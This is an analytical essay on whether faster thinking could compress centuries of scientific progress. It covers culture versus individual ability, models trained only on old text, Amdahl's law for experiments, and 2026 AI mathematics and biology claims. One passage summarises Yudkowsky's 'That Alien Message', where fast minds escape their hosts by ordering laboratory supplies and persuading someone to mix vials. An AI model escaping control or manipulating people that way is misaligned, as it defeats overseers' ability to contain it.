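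This matters for the thought experiment because a lone thinker who found a good method early would work faster from then on. But about 3,400 years passed between the tablets and Viète, partly because few people worked on mathematics and partly because people ignored good methods that already existed. Babylonian numbers used place value, so the value of a sign depended on its position, as it does with our digits. The Romans ran an empire without place value, and most Europeans kept using Roman numerals until late in the Middle Ages.

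Trying every possibility is hopeless at any speed, so speed could not replace method in the way Kruel's phrase about brute force suggests. Haggstrom (2015) made this point about searching all possible computer programs for a superhumanly intelligent one. Such programs may be vast in number but would be so small a share of the total that even geological time would be far too short to find one.

Speed helps little in a search through every possible text. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are 30ⁿ texts that are *n* symbols long, so four extra symbols multiply the number of texts by 30⁴, or 810,000. Someone who searches a million times faster can therefore cover texts about four symbols longer in the same time, which is almost no help if the proof he wants is a thousand symbols long.

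Haggstrom added that this would settle the matter only if the set of programs had no structure. A mathematician doesn't search at random, because he can often learn about a hard case from an easy one, and he can use a proof that nearly works to decide where to look next. Kruel is right that nobody could brute-force a conceptual revolution, but the Babylonian wouldn't have to, because he would work as mathematicians normally do, for much longer.

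### Does culture do most of the work?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) makes the best-known case that people owe their success more to cumulative culture than to individual cleverness. It describes European explorers who got lost in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in Australia. The local Yandruwandha people had shown them how to eat nardoo, a fern, and they ate a lot of it but kept getting weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers probably skipped the steps in the local preparation that reduce the enzyme. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

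Henrich also draws on a 2007 experiment in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a set of puzzles to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at puzzles about space, quantities and causes, but did about twice as well on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone. Children of that age are far from adult ability, so the experiment doesn't show that adults are no better than chimpanzees at reasoning.

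Tasmania is his most disputed example. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and by the time Europeans arrived its roughly 4,000 people had a much smaller set of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, and that later ones stopped. In 2004 Henrich offered an explanation. Suppose every learner copies the most skilled person around. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky and improve on it, and with more learners there is a better chance that someone does. In his model the average skill changes in each generation by:

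Δz = β(ln N + 0.577) − α

Here N is the number of learners, α is how much skill a typical copy loses, and β is how widely the copies vary. If α is nine times β, a population needs about 4,550 learners to avoid losing skill, so Tasmanians would lose skill. If α is eight times β, it needs only about 1,670, and Tasmanians would gain skill. Nobody has measured that ratio for bone tools or fishing, so the model shows that a small population could lose techniques this way, but not that Tasmania's did.

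Critics have other explanations. Dwight Read argued that Tasmanians had the tools they needed for the food they ate, which included seals and shellfish. Mark Collard and colleagues compared groups of hunter-gatherers and found that toolkit size correlated with the risk of going hungry, not with population. But Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complicated ones. Krist Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the debate in 2016 and concluded that the evidence did not support population size as a general explanation.

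Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, his mechanism doesn't fit the Babylonian well. Skills are lost when apprentices copy them badly, and an upload who never dies has no apprentices. With no copying loss (α = 0) and a population of one (N = 1), he gains 0.577β per round. Four thousand people who also lost nothing would gain about 15 times as much per round, but he gets through his rounds a million times faster. The equation describes crafts such as canoe-making, so we shouldn't trust it far outside them. But it does suggest that a sceptic needs to explain why a lone thinker would get stuck, and that the example of a small population losing its tools isn't enough.

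The nardoo story is more relevant. Even a million years of thinking would not have led Burke and Wills to the enzyme, because they needed to try things and see what happened. Most of science is the same, so the Babylonian's best chance is in mathematics.

### The case for individual ability

In *New report* (2013), a post introducing his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees came from each human being smarter, and how much from a one-time gain when our ancestors became able to accumulate knowledge at all.

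The division matters because the gap between humans and chimpanzees is some of the best evidence about what a better brain can do. Human brains are only about three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have been to the moon. If individual ability explains most of that difference, a further improvement of similar size might bring another enormous leap. If most of it came from crossing the threshold to cumulative culture, which can only be crossed once, an AI somewhat smarter than us might be only somewhat more successful.

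The two explanations are hard to separate because using a culture takes ability. A chimpanzee in a library learns nothing from the books. The Babylonian already has that ability, so neither explanation rules out his success, which depends on how much one person can do without colleagues.

Yudkowsky thought that groups are surprisingly inefficient. His example was a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky guessed that teams of up to about five people do nearly as well as the sum of their members' abilities would suggest, and that the returns from adding people get very poor somewhere between a hundred people and a billion. A reader explained that a new player on a team of 5,000 will mostly look at moves that others have already considered.

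Another reader objected that thousands of physicists at the CERN laboratory spend twenty years on work that no small team could do. The objection is fair because chess is an unusual test. Only one move can win the vote, so nearly all the other work is wasted, whereas mathematicians can divide a field between them and keep everyone's results.

### Ramanujan

Srinivasa Ramanujan is the closest we have to a real test of what one person can do alone. He grew up in southern India, and at about sixteen he got a copy of George Carr's *Synopsis*, a book for students preparing for Cambridge examinations that listed about 5,000 results with little or no proof. He worked through it and then continued doing mathematics for about ten years, mostly by himself. In January 1913 he sent G. H. Hardy, a leading mathematician at Cambridge, a letter containing about 120 theorems. Hardy recognised some as well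 known, found that he could prove others with effort, and said that a few defeated him completely.

Hardy later estimated that about two thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India was rediscovery. Bruce Berndt, who spent decades proving the results in Ramanujan's notebooks, thought the share of new work was much higher. On either estimate, Ramanujan had by himself reached results that took Europe's mathematicians generations, and had gone beyond them in places.

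But Ramanujan started with algebra, calculus and Carr's 5,000 results, so he had most of what the Babylonian lacks. He also went wrong where he lacked a method. He wrongly believed that his formula for the number of primes below a given number was remarkably accurate. Hardy traced the error to Ramanujan's ignorance of complex analysis, a branch of calculus that Carr's book hardly touched. Ramanujan had checked the formula against small numbers, where it worked well. Without a colleague, he might have built on it for years.

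Ramanujan was also one of about 300 million people in India at the time. The Babylonian in the thought experiment need only be an able mathematician, and most able mathematicians would not have done what Ramanujan did with Carr's book.

### Five million years of mathematics

Suppose that getting from Babylonian to modern mathematics took five million mathematician-years. Nobody has counted, but 100,000 mathematicians working for fifty years would be enough to make up that total, so the figure is not absurd. If W is the total work, s is the speed factor, and c is the number of years the upload needs to replace one historical mathematician-year, the calendar time is:

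T = cW/s

If working alone is no disadvantage to him, c is 1, and he needs 5,000,000/1,000,000 = 5 years. The answer depends heavily on c.

| Assumption | c | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone costs nothing | 1 | 5 years |
| He is ten times less productive alone | 10 | 50 years |
| He is a hundred times less productive alone | 100 | 500 years |
| 100,000 mathematicians achieve only as much as 316 working without overlap | 0.003 | 6 days |

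The last row reflects Yudkowsky's point about groups, under the assumption that output grows with the square root of the number of people. On that assumption, 100,000 people produce about 316 times as much as one person. Nobody has data that would settle these values, so the estimate is useful for identifying what people disagree about, not as a forecast.

The formula also leaves out the chance that he never succeeds. Suppose he needs 200 important ideas and has a 99 per cent chance of finding each one on his own. His chance of finding them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it rises to 82 per cent. These figures are too pessimistic, because there is usually more than one way to reach a result, but they show how a small blind spot could stop him where a large group would succeed.

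Kruel thought that blind spots would be the main problem, arguing that discoveries come from many people pursuing things that look useless. Benoît Mandelbrot, for example, studied fractals without any idea that film-makers would one day use them to draw landscapes. A thousand copies of the Babylonian would not help much if they all had the same tastes, but their tastes might diverge after a few centuries. A solitary mathematician could also take up seemingly useless problems for fun.

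The mathematician would also have to stay sane and interested in mathematics for five million years, which is more than fifteen times as long as our species has existed. Nobody knows whether a human being could do that alone for even a thousand years.

### Language models that have only read old books

Researchers cannot upload a Babylonian mathematician, but they have begun to train language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, only on text written up to a chosen date. They hope to see whether these "vintage" or "history" models can discover something they could not have read.

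*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest language models trained on historical text. Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of English from before 1931. The team also trained a "modern twin" on the modern web, using the same design and the same amount of computation. Comparing the two comes closer than anything else to changing what a mind has read while holding the rest fixed.

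Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks, but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. Levine and colleagues then tested whether talkie could write programs in Python, a language invented decades after its cut-off, from a few examples in the prompt. With 100 attempts per problem it solved a few, all of them with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, but inventing computing would take much more.

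Other models are smaller. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. The programmer Willison says Mr. Chatterbox was trained on 28,035 books, none later than 1899. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) is a model in Classical Chinese.

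Luo and colleagues gave several of them multiple-choice science questions from school tests, where guessing gets about 25 per cent.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions (%) | Harder questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 | 33.9 | 22.9 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3 | 27.9 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 |
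| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 |

Some of the gap comes from the style and quality of the text rather than from knowledge. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent and Qwen's fell from 66 to 54. Bad scans do more damage. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70 per cent.

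Text from after the cut-off also leaks into the training data. An early version of talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War. TypewriterLM had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because library catalogues often date a journal by its first issue, so later volumes got past the filter. It gave fully correct answers to at most 0.1 per cent of questions about events after the cut-off, but this offers limited reassurance, because it managed at most 6.2 per cent on events its training data was meant to cover.

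### Could a model discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, described in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026). It would give an AI everything people knew before 1911 and check whether the AI could produce general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

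Leaks matter far more here than in a history quiz, because one stray page of a later textbook could give the answer away. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of GPT-1900 includes some post-1900 text, so its developers trained a separate version for physics. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) reports that a project called Machina Mirabilis has already attempted the Hassabis test. It also suggests avoiding leaks by instead inventing artificial worlds with hidden laws and asking an AI to find them.

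Some researchers expect language models to fail for a deeper reason. Einstein's starting point for general relativity was the equivalence principle, the idea that someone in free fall feels no gravity. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) summarises an argument by Zahavy that Einstein could not have reached this principle by finding the shortest summary of the data, because Newton's physics faced no decisive crisis when he began. Zahavy thinks that physical experience helped Einstein and that language models lack it. If so, the uploaded Babylonian has an advantage over language models, because he has lived in a body.

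Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view in *That Alien Message*, a story in which humanity decodes a signal from a slower universe. He claimed that an ideal reasoner would consider general relativity as a hypothesis after seeing three video frames of a falling apple. But the people in his story have telescopes, modern mathematics and billions of minds, so their success would not carry over to a man with clay tablets.

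The 1911 cutoff in the Hassabis test also makes it easier than it looks. Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907, so the training data would already include the jump that Zahavy considers most important. The model would still have to find the right mathematics and work out the equations, which took Einstein years and help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. A fairer test of the jump would use an earlier cutoff, like that of *GPT-1905*, which was trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905.

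For now, we would learn very little from a model's failure to discover general relativity. GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the harder school science questions, and nobody would expect a person at that level to make the discovery. Levine and colleagues think they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but that model would still be a weak candidate. A success without leaks of later knowledge would be much more informative, because it would show that a machine could make a conceptual advance from the knowledge of an earlier time.

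### An AI that has read the library

The usual reply to the Babylonian argument is that today's AI starts with knowledge the Babylonian lacked. Developers train it on a large part of what humanity has written, including the algebra, the proofs and Turing's paper, so it doesn't need five million mathematician-years to reach modern mathematics.

This removes the premise most people have in mind when they use the example, that a new AI has ability without accumulated knowledge. It weakens Kruel's own version less. His Babylonian may have known everything his society knew, and his difficulty was with ideas that nobody had yet. An AI that has read every book is in a similar position with the next century's ideas.

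The positions differ, though, because the AI also gets the methods. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much methods matter. Kruel cited the theorem as an example of a hard problem because it took more than 350 years to prove. Wiles spent about seven years on it, working mostly alone, and then needed Richard Taylor's help to repair a gap. At a million times the speed, seven years of thought would take less than four minutes. But Wiles relied on a conjecture from the 1950s and a result that Ken Ribet proved in 1986, and nobody in 1800 BCE could have stated the problem in general form.

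The reply is strongest where existing methods are enough and the work is mainly long and difficult, and weaker where progress needs a new method, as it did before Viète. Self-improvement could involve both. An AI can read how engineers build and train systems like itself, so it knows far more about its own workings than the Babylonian could, and it can test many small changes to known techniques. But if the next large gain depends on an idea as unfamiliar as algebraic notation was to the scribe, the AI won't find that idea in the library.

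## Thinking speed and the pace of the world

An idea that isn't in the library may still be discoverable by experiment, but experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. The calendar times for the Babylonian are correct only if all his work was thinking, which is nearly true for mathematics. In most other fields, people also have to wait for cells to grow, builders to finish a laboratory or a regulator to reply.

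Suppose thinking takes up a fraction f of the time a project needs, and waiting takes up the rest. If the thinking runs s times faster and the waiting takes as long as before, the whole project runs faster by a factor of:

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Programmers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about computers with many processors. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an everyday example in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 72, which makes the trip 2.5 times faster. No car could make it more than three times faster, because the shopping still takes an hour.

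About 3,800 years separate the Babylonian from us. If everyone in his world thought a million times faster, the time they took to reach our present state would depend almost entirely on how much of those years people had spent waiting for things that faster thinking wouldn't speed up.

| Share of the time that is thinking (f) | Time needed at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33 hours |
| 99.9% | 3.8 years |
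| 99% | 38 years |
| 90% | 380 years |
| 50% | 1,900 years |

If a tenth of the time is spent waiting, extra thinking speed soon makes little difference. People who thought a hundred times faster would need 414 years, and people who thought a million times faster would need only 34 years less.

Moderna's COVID vaccine is a real case with a very small f. Moderna settled the design in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after eleven months of manufacturing and trials. The two days of design were about 0.6 per cent of the total time, and an instant design would have saved only those two days.

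Nobody can look up f for the whole of history. At any time some people were thinking while others waited, and the minimum time depends only on the longest chain of dependent steps, as it did for the steam engine and the microchip. Also, for most of those years, most people were doing neither science nor anything that scientists were waiting for. The figure of 380 years therefore illustrates how the formula behaves and is not an estimate.

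### Thinking more to wait less

The formula treats f as fixed, but a better thinker may need fewer experiments, or quicker ones. Moderna's two days were short partly because researchers had already spent years on related viruses and knew how to hold the crucial protein in shape. Let e be the factor by which someone cuts the waiting, and k the factor by which he has to increase his thinking to do it. The speed-up becomes:

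1/((1 − f)/e + kf/s)

Suppose again that f = 0.9, and that thinking a thousand times as much would remove nine tenths of the waiting. For a person thinking at normal speed, the extra thinking would take far longer than the waiting it saved. At a million times normal speed, thinking time rises from about 30 hours to 3.4 years, but waiting falls from 380 years to 38, so the total falls to about 41 years. A very fast mind should therefore be willing to think for an extremely long time to avoid one experiment, if thinking can replace it.

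People already behave this way when tests are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that programmers run half-finished code to see what breaks, because a test costs almost nothing. Engineers building a space probe can't do that, so they spend a long time getting it right and pack in as many instruments as they can.

The supplement lists several ways to shorten the wait. A researcher might find a faster test that is just as reliable, run many tests at once and separate the results afterwards, or replace a slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If each quick test is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority result of nine is right about 98 per cent of the time. But this works only if the tests' errors are independent. Nine experiments on mice can all give the same wrong answer about people, because the same differences between mice and people affect every experiment.

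Another method is to build something that works whichever theory is true. Their example is GPS, whose satellite clocks need a correction for relativity. American engineers launched a test satellite in 1977 with a correction they could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by almost exactly the amount Einstein's theory predicted, and then switched it on. This was an easy precaution because there were only two settings to allow for. It would be much harder to design a drug that works under every current theory of Alzheimer's disease.

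They also cite the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and mapped most of the genome in its last two years with better methods. The early finish is weaker evidence for their point than it sounds, because thirteen years instead of fifteen is a speed-up of only 1.15, and the planners had counted on some improvement in the methods. The much faster last two years are better evidence, but they came after eleven years of work.

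### How much is already in the data

Thought can replace an experiment only if existing data contain all or most of the answer. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, believed that we lack such data for the problems people care about most. The title of his essay *Thinkism* (2008), published on his blog The Technium, is his word for the belief that one can solve problems just by thinking about them cleverly enough. He imagined an AI smarter than any human appearing on 12 February 2045 and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

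Kelly argued that nobody could work out how the human body functions just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. Biologists would first have to do many more experiments, which run at the speed of living cells. A simulated cell could run faster, but they would have to check the simulation against real cells, which also takes time. He also thought that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. He assumed that in these fields nobody, however intelligent, could identify the right theory from the existing data. But he accepted that AI would speed up science, perhaps by a lot.

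The Higgs boson supports Kelly's argument. Theorists predicted the particle in 1964, and physicists confirmed it in 2012 with a collider that had taken well over a decade to plan and build. More thinking in 1964 might have made the theory more attractive, but it couldn't have settled whether the particle exists.

But reading can achieve more than he allowed, even in medicine. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, noticed a connection between two sets of papers that hardly ever cited each other. One described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold. The other described changes that fish oil makes to the blood, which looked likely to help. Swanson got the idea from reading alone, but it took an experiment to show where it was right. A small trial published in 1989 found that fish oil helped people with one form of the condition but not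 those with the other.

Protein folding is a more important case. As an example of thinkism, Kelly quoted a scenario in which an AI works out within hours how to design artificial proteins. In 2020 AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins well enough to replace much laboratory work. Much of the answer was evidently in the existing data. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had already spent half a century determining by experiment.

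Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message* four months before Kelly's essay. He assumed that existing data contain far more information than anyone has extracted, and that the laws behind the data are simple enough for a good reasoner to find. The people in his story receive a picture of about four million bits from another universe roughly once every ten years. After the first picture, they have two main theories of what they are looking at. The second rules out one theory, the third forces a large correction to the other, and by the fifth they can predict almost exactly what will arrive.

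He agreed that data limit what anyone can learn, since one bit can be expected to eliminate at most half the remaining possibilities. But this limit is very high. Twenty bits could in principle pick out one theory from a million, and each picture has four million bits, even if many are redundant.

Another limit, which Yudkowsky also mentions, applies to his remark about deducing relativity from a falling apple. A bit of information doesn't help answer a question if it would be the same whichever answer were true. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's and Newton's theories of gravity differ by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. Three frames of an apple would look identical under both theories, so an ideal reasoner could prefer one only on other grounds, such as simplicity. Yudkowsky allowed that the reasoner might still favour Newton's theory after three frames,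 and considering relativity as a hypothesis is far from knowing that it is correct.

The end of the story is closer to Kelly's view than one might expect. To escape, the people read the aliens' physics papers, which report experiments the aliens ran. They then send orders to alien laboratories and persuade someone to mix the vials that come in the mail. This takes three alien days, or half a billion human years. The people think roughly 60 billion times faster than their hosts, but they still have to wait for the deliveries. Kelly quoted nearly the same plan with scorn. Yudkowsky's fast thinkers still need laboratories, but he assumed that a few orders would be enough and that the products would work.

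In the 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares assume less. They think existing data are sometimes enough, and that when they aren't, a clever experimenter can get the rest faster than we would expect. They accept that the need for data may still slow an AI down. Their main example is general relativity, which they say went eight years without a test on new data, and that this didn't hold up any real scientific progress. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, and astronomers tested it during an eclipse in May 1919, about three and a half years later. The eight-year figure is right only if one counts from 1911, when Einstein had an earlier theory that predicted half the correct bending of starlight.

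Their point still holds after the correction, because general relativity already explained a small anomaly in the orbit of Mercury. Urbain Le Verrier had reported that anomaly in 1859, so some of the best evidence for the theory was available 56 years before the theory itself. But Le Verrier attributed the anomaly to an undiscovered planet near the Sun, which became known as Vulcan. This was sensible, since he had predicted the position of Neptune by similar reasoning in 1846. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, and even an excellent thinker in 1859 would have had good reason to recommend the search.

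Physics is also the most favourable subject for this argument, since its basic laws are few and apply everywhere, whereas biology is full of accidents of evolution. Nobody could deduce from general principles that nardoo contains a harmful enzyme, because the plant could easily have evolved without it. Somebody has to examine the plant, and a fast thinker can only choose better where to look first. "Sometimes sufficient" could therefore mean half of all problems in one field and one in a thousand in another, and the supplement gives no way to tell which.

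### Replaying history faster

Some writers avoid estimating f and ask what would happen if history ran faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, describes an imagined world in which everything from 1925 to 2025 happens in the ten years after 1925. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission in 1926, and the first atomic bomb explodes about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

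If everything sped up equally, including people, nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the case where technology speeds up and people do not. They suggest imagining the century as it actually happened, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions also run on fixed schedules. At ten times the usual pace, a president serving a four-year term would see about forty years' worth of new technology, roughly the span from the first desktop computers to ChatGPT.

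The comparison shows well why slow institutions would be dangerous. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis negotiations, thought that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier. But the thought experiment assumes the tenfold pace, so it can't be evidence that AI would produce it. By the formula, thinking faster could compress a century into a decade only if waiting made up less than a tenth of the century, or if AI found ways to shorten the waiting. The atomic bomb shows how hard this is to achieve. The American bomb project takes about three months in the replay, but in reality it took roughly a year just to build the first large reactor at Hanford, which made plutonium for the bomb.

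MacAskill and Moorhouse argue separately for the tenfold pace. They start from the point at which AI systems do about as much research as all human researchers. They calculate that ten times the progress would need at least 600 times the research effort by the end of the decade, because progress gets harder as the easier discoveries run out and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Physical experiments would also hold progress back, so they round the estimate up to 1,000 and multiply it by ten, allowing for a need of 10,000 times the effort. Even in their conservative scenario, where AI doesn't speed up its own software research, effort grows about ten-million-fold, far more than even this larger requirement.

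A multiplier is a questionable way to account for the time experiments take, because extra thinking can't shorten a five-year trial the way it can make up for a shortage of researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that AI researchers could reuse old data, design far better experiments and run more of them at once. They add that the overall pace is an average across fields, so even with no progress in medicine or particle physics, mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress.

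The reply about averages depends on how much of technological progress those fields make up. Suppose they make up a fifth, and everything else continues at its normal pace. To get a hundred years of progress in ten, those fields would have to advance by 460 years, because 0.2 × 460 + 0.8 × 10 = 100. That may be possible, and the other fields would surely speed up somewhat. But a decade with 460 years of progress in mathematics and ten in medicine would look very little like the replay, which is full of rockets, bombs and antibiotics.

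Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar figure for biology in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and can use any equipment that a computer can control. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The datacenter would have no farms, mines or laboratories of its own, so the AIs would depend on the outside world for nearly everything except thinking.

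Amodei drew on economics to argue that a project may gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He listed five possible limits. The outside world moves at its own speed, and the necessary data may not exist. Some systems are too complex to predict. If small errors double every day, for example, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days. Human laws and habits also limit what can be done, as do the laws of physics. He expected that greater intelligence would eventually make it possible to get around many of these limits, for example by inventing a better measuring tool.

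He guessed that AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 years. He was even open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. These views are consistent because many experiments can run at the same time, but some can't start until earlier ones finish. Suppose a treatment needs eight rounds of animal experiments, each lasting six months and depending on the one before. It will take four years. Testing a thousand such treatments at the same time would also take four years, and none could be ready after one year.

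Faster thinking alone would not produce Amodei's tenfold gain. At the top of his range, s = 100, the formula gives a factor of ten only if waiting is about 9 per cent of the time, which seems far too little for biology. His estimate depends on better ideas and on running many projects at once. He argued that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that cleverer people could have made many of these discoveries sooner. His best example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Nobody recognised that use until about 25 years after CRISPR was first observed.

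A lack of insight probably explains some of that delay, but not all of it. Researchers worked out that CRISPR was a defence by matching pieces of it to the DNA of known viruses. When a Japanese team first reported the repeats in 1987, the databases held very few viruses to match. A genius in 1987 might have guessed the answer, but would have struggled to check it. Amodei's essay usefully describes what would limit a country of geniuses, but he assumes the geniuses exist and says that whether and when they will arrive is a separate question.

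### One technology at a time

These estimates all concern whole fields or the whole of technology. In July 2026, Epoch AI recommended estimating one technology at a time, under one set of assumptions about the AI workers, an exercise similar to the Roman production chains. It was responding to predictions that superhuman AI would produce things like near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. The technology might be a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onward, and the workers might be AIs that each match a human remote employee and run on a single high-end chip. Repeating the estimate with different assumptions would show how much the answer depends on them.

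Epoch AI argues that little earlier work has done this, because most of it measures something else. Estimates of economic growth, for instance, don't show when anyone will be able to build a particular weapon. Studies of how fast living things multiply show that physical growth can be very fast, since a fruit fly population can double in days, but they don't show whether factories could grow at that rate. The only public example Epoch AI could find of the kind of work it wants is Damon Binder's study of energy. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that its capacity could double in weeks.

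A more serious worry is that the future is too uncertain for any of this to work. Epoch AI answers with two successes, and admits to having picked them because they were successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed v, and its mass falls from m₀ to m₁ as it burns fuel, it gains a speed of:

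Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁)

Liquid hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s. To gain 9 km/s, roughly what it takes to reach orbit, a rocket must start out about seven times as heavy as it ends up. With gunpowder, at around 1 km/s, it would have to start out about 8,000 times as heavy. Tsiolkovsky could see from this that liquid fuel might work and that gunpowder wouldn't.

Arthur C. Clarke did something similar with communications satellites, about 19 years ahead of time. He chose the right orbit, but expected crews to live on board to keep the equipment working. Both men showed that something was possible and roughly how it would work, which is what Epoch AI says this kind of study does best. Neither worked out how long it would take, which the proposal requires, so the examples support the first half of the exercise better than the second.

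The remaining objection is that nobody can model a mind far better than their own. Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If these AIs could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. Otherwise the question stays open, but people would at least know which further ability they disagree about. This seems much more useful than asking whether a hundred scientists could conquer Rome.

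### Mathematics and the laboratory in 2026

If waiting holds a fast thinker back, AI should pull ahead sooner in mathematics than in laboratory science. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript contains a claimed answer to an algebra question that has been open since the 1940s.

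A month earlier, OpenAI had claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that it took 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 to write it in a formal language and verify it.

Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the 722 manuscripts as a whole. OpenAI checked many of the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and acknowledges that the others may contain errors. An independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results. The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a sign error, and the other two depended on it. Mint reports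 that OpenAI revised 14 more. Those 17 are about 2 per cent of the total, but the true error rate could be much higher because independent reviewers have barely started.

So mathematics involves waiting too, once other people have to be convinced. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and experts were not satisfied that it was complete until about 2006. If checking the Navier–Stokes solution takes a year, the model's 105 hours will have been about 1 per cent of the total time. Lean can shorten the wait, though someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. An AI could also skip the wait and build on its own unchecked results, but it would risk repeating what happened to those three manuscripts on a larger scale.

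The laboratory case comes from Anthropic, which claimed in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that its Claude model had made a discovery with "only high-level direction" from its scientists. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, 950 agents running on Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 to examine further. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a row of short DNA repeats beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for a mystery protein. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* points out, so the claim to novelty depends on the rest of the system.

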